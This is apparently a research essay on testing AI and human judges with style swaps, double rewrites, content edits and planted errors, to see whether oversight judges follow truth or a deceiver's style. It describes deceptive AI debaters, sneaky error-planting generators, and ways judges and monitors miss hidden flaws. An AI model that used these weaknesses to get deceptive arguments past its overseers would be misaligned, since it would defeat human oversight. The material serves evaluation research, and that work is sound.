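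A study with few speakers can then give a badly misleading result by chance. With these made-up figures, experiments with ten speakers would mostly produce accuracies from 38% to 70%, however many judges took part. Levine uses this argument against a 2020 study by Stel and colleagues, in which distrustful judges rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by as much as 2.09 standard deviations. Stel and colleagues attributed this to judges' false beliefs about cues to lying. Levine replies that behaviours such as looking away indicate neither lying nor honesty, so judges who rely on them should perform at about chance. To do much worse than chance, judges need a strongly misleading cue or an unusual set of mismatched speakers. He doesn't show that the speakers in that study were mismatched.

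Levine's account is in some tension with his report that accuracy varies little between studies. If demeanour differed as much between speakers as in the example, small studies should disagree more. They may agree because many experiments use the same people as liars and as truth-tellers. An honest-looking person is then easy to judge when truthful and hard to judge when lying, and the two effects on accuracy cancel out.

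*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*) supports this. It analysed more than 45,000 judgements of speakers who each gave several statements. Accuracy did not depend on the speaker overall. Individual statements explained 21% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between judges explained less than 0.01%. The same speaker's lies and truths differed in how easy they were to judge, as one would expect if demeanour stays the same while honesty changes.

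### Rewriting messages and selecting speakers

Wu and colleagues changed the messages, while Levine and colleagues sorted speakers and left their statements unchanged, which avoids rewriting errors. But speakers who seem dishonest when they tell the truth may also differ in what they say. For example, they may give vaguer accounts or tell true but unlikely stories. Judges who disbelieve them could then be responding to content.

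The selection can also be circular. If an experimenter identifies honest-looking liars by asking earlier viewers whom they believed, new viewers will probably believe the same people. That would show that viewers make the same mistakes, but not that demeanour causes them. Giving another group of judges only the transcripts would help, because if the mismatched speakers still mislead readers, the cause is something in their words.

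A better solution is to have the same speaker perform every combination of manner and honesty. In *Sincerity vs. honesty*, 801 people watched an interview with the spokesperson of a company in crisis, who behaved sincerely or insincerely and gave honest or dishonest answers. This crosses manner with truth, as RM-Bench does with text, and prevents differences between speakers from affecting the results. However, the experiment measured how audiences reacted to the spokesperson, not how well they detected lies. An acted manner may also be cruder than a natural one.

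Experimenters could use selection on AI judges as well. From an existing collection, they could pick fake articles that already sound sober and real ones that already sound sensational, and compare the detector's accuracy on these with its accuracy on typical articles. The apostrophes and claims would stay as they were because no machine would have rewritten the text. The selected articles might be unusual in other respects, such as topic, and a test set of 1,500 may contain few of them. If a detector lost about as much accuracy in this test as in one that rewrites articles by machine, the most likely reason would be that it relies on style, since rewriting an article keeps its topic and selection involves no machine rewriting.

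## Separating the effect of an edit from the effect of being rewritten

Selecting existing texts works only if the collection contains enough lies that already sound honest, and a trained deceiver may write very few. Most style swaps therefore use a language model to rewrite the arguments, but the model rarely changes only what the prompt asks for. A model that shortens an answer may also correct the spelling, tidy the layout and make the tone more formal, and the judge may react to any of these changes. Wu and colleagues did not control for this in their news experiment. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect rewrites, which would change only the intended feature, intractable and uses approximations instead.

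Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) also accept that rewrites are imperfect, but in *RATE* they correct for the side effects by rewriting every text twice.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the score that a reward model gives to answer *y* to prompt *x*. Imagine two versions of each answer that differ in a single attribute, such as length or an opening phrase. Version *y*₁ has the attribute and version *y*₀ lacks it. The average treatment effect (ATE) of the attribute is the average difference between their scores:

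ATE = average of [*R*(*x*, *y*₁) − *R*(*x*, *y*₀)]

In practice, only one of the two versions exists. The naive estimate compares answers that have the attribute with other answers that don't. This goes wrong when the attribute tends to occur with something else. If helpful answers are usually longer, a reward model that rewards only length will seem to reward helpfulness.

A rewrite can supply the missing version, but comparing it with the original is biased, because only one of the two texts has gone through the rewriter. Reber and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite its own rewrite to restore the original attribute, and compare the two rewritten texts:

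if the original had the attribute: effect = *R*(rewritten twice) − *R*(rewritten once)

if the original lacked it: effect = *R*(rewritten once) − *R*(rewritten twice)

The average over all the answers estimates the ATE. The original's score plays no part in it.

In this example with invented scores, a judge adds 1 point to a maths solution if its sentences start with "So" and 2 points if its layout is tidy. The rewriter should only change the openings, but it always tidies the layout too. The honest solution was already tidy and the dishonest one wasn't.

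| Solution | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "So", tidy: 7 | "Note that", tidy: 6 | "So", tidy: 7 |
| Dishonest | "Note that", untidy: 3 | "So", tidy: 6 | "Note that", tidy: 5 |

The true effect of "So" is 1 point. The naive estimate, which compares the two originals, is 7 − 3 = 4. It is too high because the honest solution is also tidier and has slightly better content. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 7 − 6 = 1 for the honest solution and 6 − 3 = 3 for the dishonest one, an average of 2. Comparing the two rewrites of each solution gives the correct effect for both, 7 − 6 = 1 and 6 − 5 = 1.

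If both originals had been untidy, the honest one would have scored 5. The single-rewrite estimates would then have been −1 and 3, which happen to average to the right answer, but the separate estimates for honest and dishonest solutions would still have been badly wrong.

### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that, if two assumptions hold, their estimate is right on average and gets closer to the true effect as the number of texts grows.

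The first condition is that the side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute. In the example, tidiness must add 2 points with either opening. The second is that the features that rewriting disturbs end up matching the rewriter's habits, whatever the original was like and whichever way the attribute changed. A second rewrite then makes a text no tidier, on average, than the first did.

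The first assumption is a problem for judges that only accept or reject. Suppose the judge in the example accepts any solution that scores at least 5. It would reject an untidy lie that scored 4 but accept the same lie with "So" in front. After tidying, the two versions score 6 and 7, and the judge accepts both. Adding "So" then seems to have no effect, even though it changed the verdict on the original. If a judge gives a score or a probability, the experimenter should use that instead of the verdict.

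### What the correction changed

Reber and colleagues tested their method on a case with a known answer. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel, and scored the reviews with FsfairX, the same reward model that did badly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. Typos should lower a review's score, but starting with a vowel should have no effect. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to change whether they began with a vowel. They told it to change nothing else, but it also corrected typos.

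One review scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after a rewrite that made it begin with a consonant, and still −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect. Across the whole set, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the share of misspelt words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

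The second rewrite mattered less in two other tests. One measured the effect of length on a classifier that rates how positive a review is, and varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't move. The other test measured the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM while making helpful answers increasingly complex. Both rewriting methods gave fairly steady estimates, though the double rewrite was again steadier.

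They then applied the method to FsfairX, ArmoRM and a reward model from the company NCSOFT, using film reviews, explanations from an online forum and AI assistants' answers. The naive estimates were much larger than the corrected ones for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for positive sentiment. NCSOFT designed its model to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including its preference for length. According to the corrected estimates, NCSOFT's model improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

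The paper prints ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly picked forum answers, which give an idea of how much rewriting alone can affect a score. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when the comparison is between each original and its first rewrite, but only 0.002 higher when it is between the two rewrites. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but in this sample most of the apparent effect disappears when GPT-4o has rewritten both texts.

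Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. FsfairX's results on RM-Bench seem to contradict this, since they didn't rely on a naive comparison, but the differences in length were much larger there. In the one forum answer that Reber and colleagues print in full, GPT-4o lengthened the text only from about 70 words to 120, so a small bonus per extra word would have had much less effect.

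### Making smaller edits

Another approach is to keep the side effects small in the first place. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to explain in words why a reward model prefers one answer to another, for example because the preferred answer "directly answers the question before providing additional context". They test each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removing it from the higher-scoring one, and checking whether the scores move as predicted. They compare originals with single rewrites, so any side effects remain in their results.

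They compared three ways of editing. In random perturbation, the rewriter makes an arbitrary edit and is not told which behaviour is under study. In direct rewriting, the prompt specifies the behaviour to add or remove. In evidence-guided rewriting, a language model first checks that the behaviour distinguishes the two answers and picks out the exact words that show it. The rewriter then edits around those words, with instructions to preserve everything else, including the answer's errors.

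GPT-5-mini rewrote answers from 50 pairs. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini then graded the rewrites from 1 (the edit failed or heavily altered the answer) to 10 (the edit succeeded with minimal changes).

| Method | Adding, GPT-5-mini's grade | Adding, GPT-4.1-mini's grade | Removing, GPT-5-mini's grade | Removing, GPT-4.1-mini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |
| Direct | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
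| Evidence-guided | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |

The random edits were bound to get low grades because they weren't attempts to add or remove the behaviour. The useful comparison is between the other two methods, which hardly differ at adding a behaviour but differ by about a point at removing one. Better editing doesn't explain all of that gap, because the evidence-guided method discards unclear cases before it starts, which makes its task easier. GPT-5-mini was also grading its own work, and no person graded the rewrites.

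An example from He and colleagues shows that a minimal edit can still change more than it was meant to. The question is why cattle can fly, and the original answer is muddled, with a mention of cattle's "wings or the ability to fly" before the conclusion that they can't fly naturally. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front to make the answer more direct, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. He and colleagues count this as an effect of answering directly, but the edit also added a clear, correct statement to a confused answer.

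Evidence-guided editing suits a narrow tell, such as a stock phrase. The experimenter may not need a language model for a tell this simple, because a script can replace every "Note that" with "So" and leave the rest untouched. A deceiver's general manner is spread over the whole argument, so small edits can't remove it.

### Applying this to honest and dishonest arguments

In a style swap, both conditions should go through the same rewriter. It could rewrite each argument in the other side's style for the swapped condition, then rewrite that version back into the original style for the matched condition. The second rewrite is affordable, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

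The experimenter should average the effect of the style swap separately for honest and dishonest arguments. The average for honest arguments measures how much a deceiver's style lowers the judge's trust in a true argument, and the average for dishonest arguments measures how much an honest debater's style raises its trust in a false one.

One weakness is that the matched arguments have been rewritten twice and the swapped ones only once. This is harmless if the second pass has no further side effects, but damage to the content can build up. If each pass switched 10% of the solutions between correct and incorrect, as in the worked example, judge A would score 0.74 in the swapped condition and 0.69 in the matched one. It would seem to do better when the style was misleading, even though it ignores style completely.

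A possible remedy is to rewrite each argument in a neutral style first, then rewrite that neutral version in each of the two styles, so that the arguments in both conditions have been rewritten twice. If the rewriter made mistakes equally often in either style, Judge A would score 0.69 in both conditions, and the gap would correctly be zero.

Reber and colleagues' vowel test also suggests a way to check whether the side effects cancel. The experimenter could add typos to the dishonest arguments only, repeat the whole procedure, and see whether the estimated effect of style has changed. If it has, the correction isn't working for that rewriter and judge.

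### Checking that the truth survived

Telling the rewriter to preserve the meaning is sensible but not enough. Some of GPT-4o's rewrites in *RATE* changed facts or the task. GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to" when asked to make a description of a criminal justice degree more negative. When the text to be rewritten was an assistant's question about what "task rabbit" meant, it explained the term instead of rewriting the question.

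Rewriters can also add content. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of language models that improve people's arguments, found that Llama 3.1 invented more references when the original cited some. It didn't appear to check the logic. In a style swap, an invented reference could make a lie more convincing without changing its conclusion.

For maths problems with known answers, software can confirm that a wrong solution still ends in a wrong answer. Other arguments need broader checks. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) rewrite texts to test which surface features sway a panel of judges. When they ask for a shorter version, they instruct the rewriter to keep the claims, sentiment and numbers, and they discard rewrites that fail automatic checks. Neither step requires knowing the right answer, but a program that confirms every number is still present could easily miss a deleted "not".

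People catch subtler changes. Annotators in *Say It Another Way* (2025) found a paraphrase that had turned a loose connection into a cause. The original described a slow day at a crisis centre, with only two people coming in. In the paraphrase, the low attendance was "making it a slow day". The change hardly matters here, but an argument may depend on this kind of link.

For a false argument, a checker could mark the flaw in the original and then look for it in both rewrites. If checkers find the flaw intact in all 100 randomly chosen false arguments, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the rewriter removes it in fewer than about 3% of similar arguments. True arguments need their own sample, since a rewriter may correct errors more often than it introduces them. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) similarly separates supported from refuted claims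 when reporting how rewriting changes a verifier's confidence.

Discarding failed rewrites can bias the sample. If the rewriter tends to repair subtle flaws and leave blatant ones, the flaws in the arguments that pass the check will be mostly blatant. Experimenters should at least report how many arguments they discarded from each side.

### Repaired and weakened lies

The second rewrite can't recover content that the first one removed. Reber and colleagues give the example of an answer that named five hit songs from the early 2000s and scored 0.102. GPT-4o made it less helpful by cutting it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s", which scored 0.059. When asked to make that version helpful again, GPT-4o wrote a friendlier introduction but named no songs, and the score rose only to 0.068. For this answer, the double-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.009, whereas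 comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 0.043. Failures like this may explain some of the difference between the naive and corrected estimates for helpfulness.

The same thing happens when the rewriter repairs a lie. Suppose a dishonest solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25, and the rewriter corrects this to 2.875 while changing the style. There is no reason for the second rewrite to bring the mistake back, so both versions are now right, and a careful judge accepts both. The repair cancels out of the gap and can't be detected there, but the experimenter wrongly counts both acceptances as false.

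A weakened lie is harder to notice because it is still false, so checking the argument's truth would not reveal the change. The rewriter might hedge the central claim, or state the faulty step so plainly that anyone would see it. The gap would then correctly measure how much style matters for this easier lie, but a judge that follows style mainly on difficult arguments would show a smaller gap than it would on the deceiver's own work.

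The correction leaves out the original scores, but they are still useful. A lie and its twice-rewritten version have the same style, so if the judge accepts far fewer of the rewritten lies, the rewriting has probably made them easier to catch. It may instead have removed some other feature that made the judge more likely to accept them, so a person would need to read a sample of both versions to find out which happened.

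## Changing the content and watching the verdict

A judge that accepts everything would pass a style-swap test, which only checks that the verdict stays the same when it should. Editing the content tests whether the judge changes its verdict when it should.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both properties in the same judges:

invariance = share of edits that keep the truth the same after which the verdict also stays the same

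sensitivity = share of edits that change the truth after which the verdict also changes

A judge that always returns "correct" has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Both are useless and average 0.5, so the paper reports the two figures separately.

The seven judges were language models that decided whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Human annotators determined which edits changed the correct verdict. Each judge gave a graded score, and the experimenters chose the cut-offs to compare the judges at similar levels of invariance. The judges' invariance was 0.945, but their sensitivity was only 0.319, meaning they kept their verdict after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed it.

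The judges were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than when it made the claim more certain ("substantially and consistently improves" instead of "may improve"). The difference in sensitivity was 0.121, and all seven judges showed it. The paper's definition of sensitivity counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction. Subtracting wrong changes from correct ones, as in the worked model, avoids this problem.

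### Edited film reviews and contrast sets

Researchers were using content edits to test models before language models served as judges. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews while changing as little as possible. A simple classifier trained on original reviews got 80% of the originals right but only 51% of the revised ones, no better than guessing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make similar edits to ten standard datasets, and called each group of edited items a contrast set. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model scored 79.9 on the originals and 54.2 on the edited versions. To check that the edits hadn't just made the items harder,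 they also tested people on four of the datasets. On film reviews, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

### One solution and two ways to spoil it

Suppose the task is to simplify the fraction 16/64. The table shows a correct solution and two corrupted versions. The sentences in all three start with "So", like the honest model's sentences in the worked example.

| Version | Solution | Answer | Reasoning |
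|---|---|---|---|
| Original | So divide the top and bottom by 16, which gives 1 and 4. So the answer is 1/4. | Right | Sound |
| One wrong step | So divide the top and bottom by 16, which gives 1 and 6. So the answer is 1/6. | Wrong | Unsound |
| Right by luck | So cross out the 6 in the top and bottom, which leaves 1 and 4. So the answer is 1/4. | Right | Unsound |

Judge B accepts all three because of how they start. A judge that works out the answer itself and reads only the last line accepts the original, rejects the version that ends in 1/6, and accepts the crossing-out. A judge that follows the reasoning accepts only the original. An experimenter who tested only the version with one wrong step therefore couldn't tell whether a judge had followed the reasoning or only compared answers.

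Whether the crossing-out should count as correct depends on the standard. OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment labelled solutions by their final answers, so its verifiers would have been right to accept the crossing-out. Under a stricter grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a solution is correct only if it is "both logically sound and arrives at the correct final answer". The stricter standard seems better for testing an overseer. A judge hardly needs the argument if it can work out the answer by itself, but when a question is too hard for that, it can check only the reasoning.

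Even the single wrong step required two changes, because the 6 also appears in the final answer. If the experimenter had left 1/4 at the end, the solution would have contradicted itself, and a judge could have noticed that without doing the division. In a longer solution, the experimenter has to carry the mistake through every later line that uses the number.

### A test with pairs of medical answers

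Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdict follows the content of a medical answer. They used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, each with a rubric, a set of criteria written by clinicians that a good answer should meet. They sampled 500 conversations and picked one criterion for each. A small language model, Mistral-7B, wrote two answers to each conversation, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged each answer separately against the same criterion. This gave 493 usable pairs.

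| Judge's verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flip: accepted only the answer meant to meet the criterion | 186 | 37.7% |
| Wrong flip: accepted only the answer meant to violate it | 88 | 17.8% |
| No flip: accepted both | 107 | 21.7% |
| No flip: rejected both | 112 | 22.7% |

The verdict did not change in 219 pairs, or 44.4%. (The paper's text gives 39.6%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Correct flips exceeded wrong ones by about 20 percentage points, compared with 60 for judge A in the worked model. The 20-point margin corresponds to 60% accuracy on individual answers, only slightly better than chance.

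Bagaria and colleagues treat the unchanged verdicts as evidence that the judge often fails to respond to the answer. But a weak judge also rarely flips, as in the worked model. This judge accepted 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. If its verdicts on the two answers in a pair were unrelated, it would flip correctly on 36% of pairs, flip wrongly on 16%, and give the same verdict on 48%. The actual figures are close to these, with slightly fewer unchanged verdicts. They show that the judge was bad at this task, but not that something other than the answer kept its verdict from changing.

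Mistral-7B wrote both answers in each pair from scratch, so the pairs weren't strict content edits either. The answers could differ in length, tone and medical detail as well as in whether they met the criterion, and any of these differences could have caused a flip, including a correct one. Mistral-7B may also have failed to follow its instructions. If an answer that was supposed to meet the criterion didn't, the judge was right to reject it, but the experimenters counted the rejection as a mistake. They inspected the pairs by hand but report no error rate. Both models have only about 7 billion parameters, so the 37.7% is a poor guide to how current frontier models would do.

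In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept each answer the same and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% of answers by a Llama model. The judge marked 82.4% of the Gemma answers as failing both the original criterion and its reverse. This can be correct, because an answer that never mentions blood tests fails both "recommends a blood test" and its reverse, "advises against a blood test". The experimenters would need to word each reversal so that every answer met exactly one version, for example with "does not recommend a blood test".

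### Verdicts predicted from the rubric alone

Bagaria and colleagues also tested how well they could predict the judge's verdicts without seeing the answers. They collected Qwen's verdicts on ordinary answers by four models, then trained a small classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers, and guessing would give 0.50. Plain accuracy would be misleading because always predicting the more common verdict would be right 78 to 89% of the time on the main set of conversations.

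So the rubric carries a lot of information about the verdict. The judge may be reacting to how a criterion is worded, since words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria it marked as failed. But some criteria are also harder to meet. If most models leave out exact doses, anyone who reads "gives the exact dose" can guess that the answer probably failed, and a perfect judge's verdicts would be just as predictable.

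Bagaria and colleagues recognise this problem and ran the experiments with paired answers and reversed criteria to address it. But the paired answers don't support the idea that the criterion determines the verdict. A judge that mostly followed the criterion should have given both answers the same verdict more often than chance, and Qwen did so slightly less often than chance. A more direct check would be to have doctors judge the same answers and train a classifier on their verdicts. If the rubric predicted the doctors' verdicts equally well, differences in difficulty would be a sufficient explanation.

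### Rating a single verdict without knowing the answer

Content edits measure how a judge behaves on average, but an overseer also wants to know which particular verdicts to trust. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this for panels of language models that choose between two answers by majority vote. Their method doesn't need to know which answer is correct. It combines three warning signs:

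- *u* is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
- *c* is high when individual judges are unsure or when their confidence doesn't fit what the rest of the panel would predict.
- *s* is high when preferences change after the experimenters swap the order of the answers or reword the judging instructions.

Each sign is a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to a set of reference items. The risk score is:

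risk = 1 − [(1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)]^(1/3)

For instance, an item with percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 has a risk of 0.79. If a dataset has no results for swapped or reworded versions, the score uses only *u* and *c*.

The scores helped decide which verdicts to check. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the panel's majority was wrong on 23% of items overall but only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The method also flagged some verdicts on which the judges agreed. One panel of 17 judges voted unanimously for the wrong answer, but its preferences were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, and the item's risk score was 0.97.

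However, swapping the order and rewording the instructions test only invariance, because neither changes which answer is right. Suppose a panel consists of several copies of judge B. They agree with one another, are confident, and give the same verdict in either order, so their mistakes would get low risk scores. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when judges share errors. A content edit that changes which answer is right would expose this panel, because none of its members would change their verdict. It therefore makes sense to use content edits to decide whether to use a panel at all, and the risk score to choose which of its verdicts a person should check.

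### Planted errors in proofs and papers

In mathematics, software can sometimes confirm that an edit has broken an argument. For *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) took correct proofs of competition problems written in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. They had Claude Opus 4.5 make one small change to each proof, such as citing the wrong one of two similar assumptions, and kept the changed proof only if Lean's software could parse it but it failed the proof check. The theorem is still true, so knowing the answer doesn't help the judge, as with the crossed-out 6.

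The judge saw the correct and the broken proof together and succeeded only if it picked the correct one in both orders. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. On the 50 pairs with a small change, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 46% and GPT-5.2 on 26%. With so few pairs, the standard error of the 46% figure is about 7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 had also planted the errors itself, which could have affected its score. Newer models have replaced both, so the results are more useful for showing how much a judge's accuracy depends on the kind of error than for assessing current models.

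CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, shows this best. It scored 100% when the wrong "proof" was Python code instead of Lean, 28% on the small changes, and 2% on long, elaborate wrong proofs. It would have looked perfect in a test that used only the Python examples. Only the small changes are content edits, since the Python code and the elaborate proofs were new text.

The result of planting an error in a long argument is harder to interpret, because one flaw may not decide the verdict. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes an experiment in which good research papers were edited to break their logic, and automatic reviews of the original and edited versions were compared. The reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning. The experiment measured the average change in the reviews instead of requiring each one to mention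 the flaw, because a reviewer might reasonably give more space to another weakness. In a debate, too, if a debater makes five good points and the experimenter spoils one, a careful judge might still rule for that debater, so the experimenter should spoil the point on which the answer depends.

### When the judge can spot the edit

An edited argument may contain signs of editing, such as a sentence that doesn't fit the ones around it. Kaushik and colleagues checked for this by training classifiers to tell original film reviews from ones revised by crowd workers, who had tried to make few changes and keep the reviews coherent. BERT, a language model from 2018, could still tell them apart 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

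This did little harm in the film reviews, because the workers had turned praise into criticism as often as the reverse, so knowing that someone had edited a review didn't reveal its opinion. In most planted-error tests, however, every edited argument is wrong and every original is right, so a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting anything that looks edited, without checking a single step.

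Experimenters can deal with a judge that reacts to any edit by editing the correct versions too. For 16/64, they could change "which gives 1 and 4" to "which gives 1 on top and 4 below", which is still right. Both versions would then contain an edit in the same place. Chen and colleagues' measure of invariance serves a similar purpose, since such a judge would score badly on it.

Experimenters can also repair false arguments. For example, they could correct the faulty division in the room-painting solution from OpenAI's experiment, carry the correction through to the final answer, and leave the rest of the deceiver's writing unchanged. A judge that checks the arithmetic should now accept the solution, but one that recognises the deceiver's style would still reject it, as would one that rejects edited text. A judge that accepts everything would also accept it, so a test needs both repairs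 and planted errors.

An experimenter can sometimes change the correct verdict without editing the argument. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. It used internet standards, where a newer document often replaces an older one. Each question asks which document specified something on a given date. Citing the old document is right if the date is before the document was replaced and wrong if it is after. Changing only the date in the question can therefore change the correct verdict, with no sign of editing in the answer. In a pilot study, this exposed a model that flagged nearly every old document whatever the date, and so would have caught most of the outdated citations without comparing any dates.

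The judge also had to give the right reason. A judge that rejected an outdated citation because of a supposed error in its content got no credit. This makes lucky rejections less likely to earn credit, although a judge's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.

The same judge could do well or badly depending on what else it read. Shah and colleagues gave the judges short descriptions of an old document and its replacement, either alone or with an official-looking record. In half of the 48 cases, they had deleted the replacement from the record, so that it wrongly listed the old document as still in force.

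| Judge | Caught from the descriptions alone, out of 24 | Caught with the faulty record, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges could usually work out that one document had replaced the other, but often failed to when the record stated an answer. Calling the record an unverified note restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still valid. A content edit therefore measures a judge only under the conditions tested. A judge that passes when it sees only the argument might fail when a deceiver can also cite an authoritative source, so the test should include whatever material the judge will have when deployed.

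### Errors that a deceiver would choose

Like the wrong answers in RM-Bench, planted errors may be easier to catch than a deceiver's own. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions with expert notes on the errors, acknowledges this limitation and suggests that future work use adversarial training to make the errors resemble those of an AI system trying to avoid detection. The sneaky generator in *SPC* learned to plant errors through this kind of training.

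A strong judge can miss errors even when nobody tried to hide them. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, although all 48 contained critical errors. Showing it a correct solution or taking a majority vote over five verdicts didn't fix this. Leading models scored above 90% on ProofBench, a standard test of proof checking, so a high score on one set of proofs didn't guarantee reliability on harder ones.

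Planted errors aren't always easier to spot, though. A tiny random slip in a formal proof may be harder to catch than the mistakes models usually make. Experimenters can check this by running the judge on planted errors and on some of the deceiver's known lies about the same problems. If it catches 90% of the planted errors and 60% of the lies, the planted errors make it look better than it is. Repairing the deceiver's own arguments also helps, because the deceiver chose the flaw in the original version.

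Passing a content edit test can't prove that a judge tracks the truth in general. Gardner and colleagues make this point about contrast sets, which can show that a model is wrong near a particular example but not that it is right everywhere nearby. A judge that detects changed numbers may still miss a hidden assumption.

### Somebody has to know the truth

To make a content edit, the experimenter must know that the original argument is right and that the change makes it wrong, or the reverse. The studies above relied on Lean's checker, an official index of documents, or human annotators, who are the least certain of the three. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if agreement on its direction was at least 0.75, which probably removes subtle edits that careful people would dispute. Requiring the judge to point to the error can create new disputes because, according to *FindTheFlaws*, experts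 find it hard to agree on exactly where an error is even when they know the right answer.

Developers still need known answers when a language model makes the edits. Gardner and colleagues point out that automatically editing an example so that its correct label changes usually requires a model that can already do the task. But if developers had a trusted model that could already tell right arguments from wrong ones on the questions that matter, they could use it as the judge.

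An experimenter may be able to insert a definite mistake into an argument without knowing whether the whole argument is correct. For example, they could change a correct sum in the middle of a proof that nobody has fully checked. If later steps depend on that sum, a judge that gives a probability should not become more confident that the proof is sound. It need not become less confident either, because the proof may already have been wrong. If only 40% of the original proofs are sound, even a perfect judge would change its verdict on only 40% of them. A low rate of changed verdicts is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter knows roughly how many proofs were sound to begin with. The method also tests only the steps that the experimenter understands, and a deceiver can put its errors in the others.
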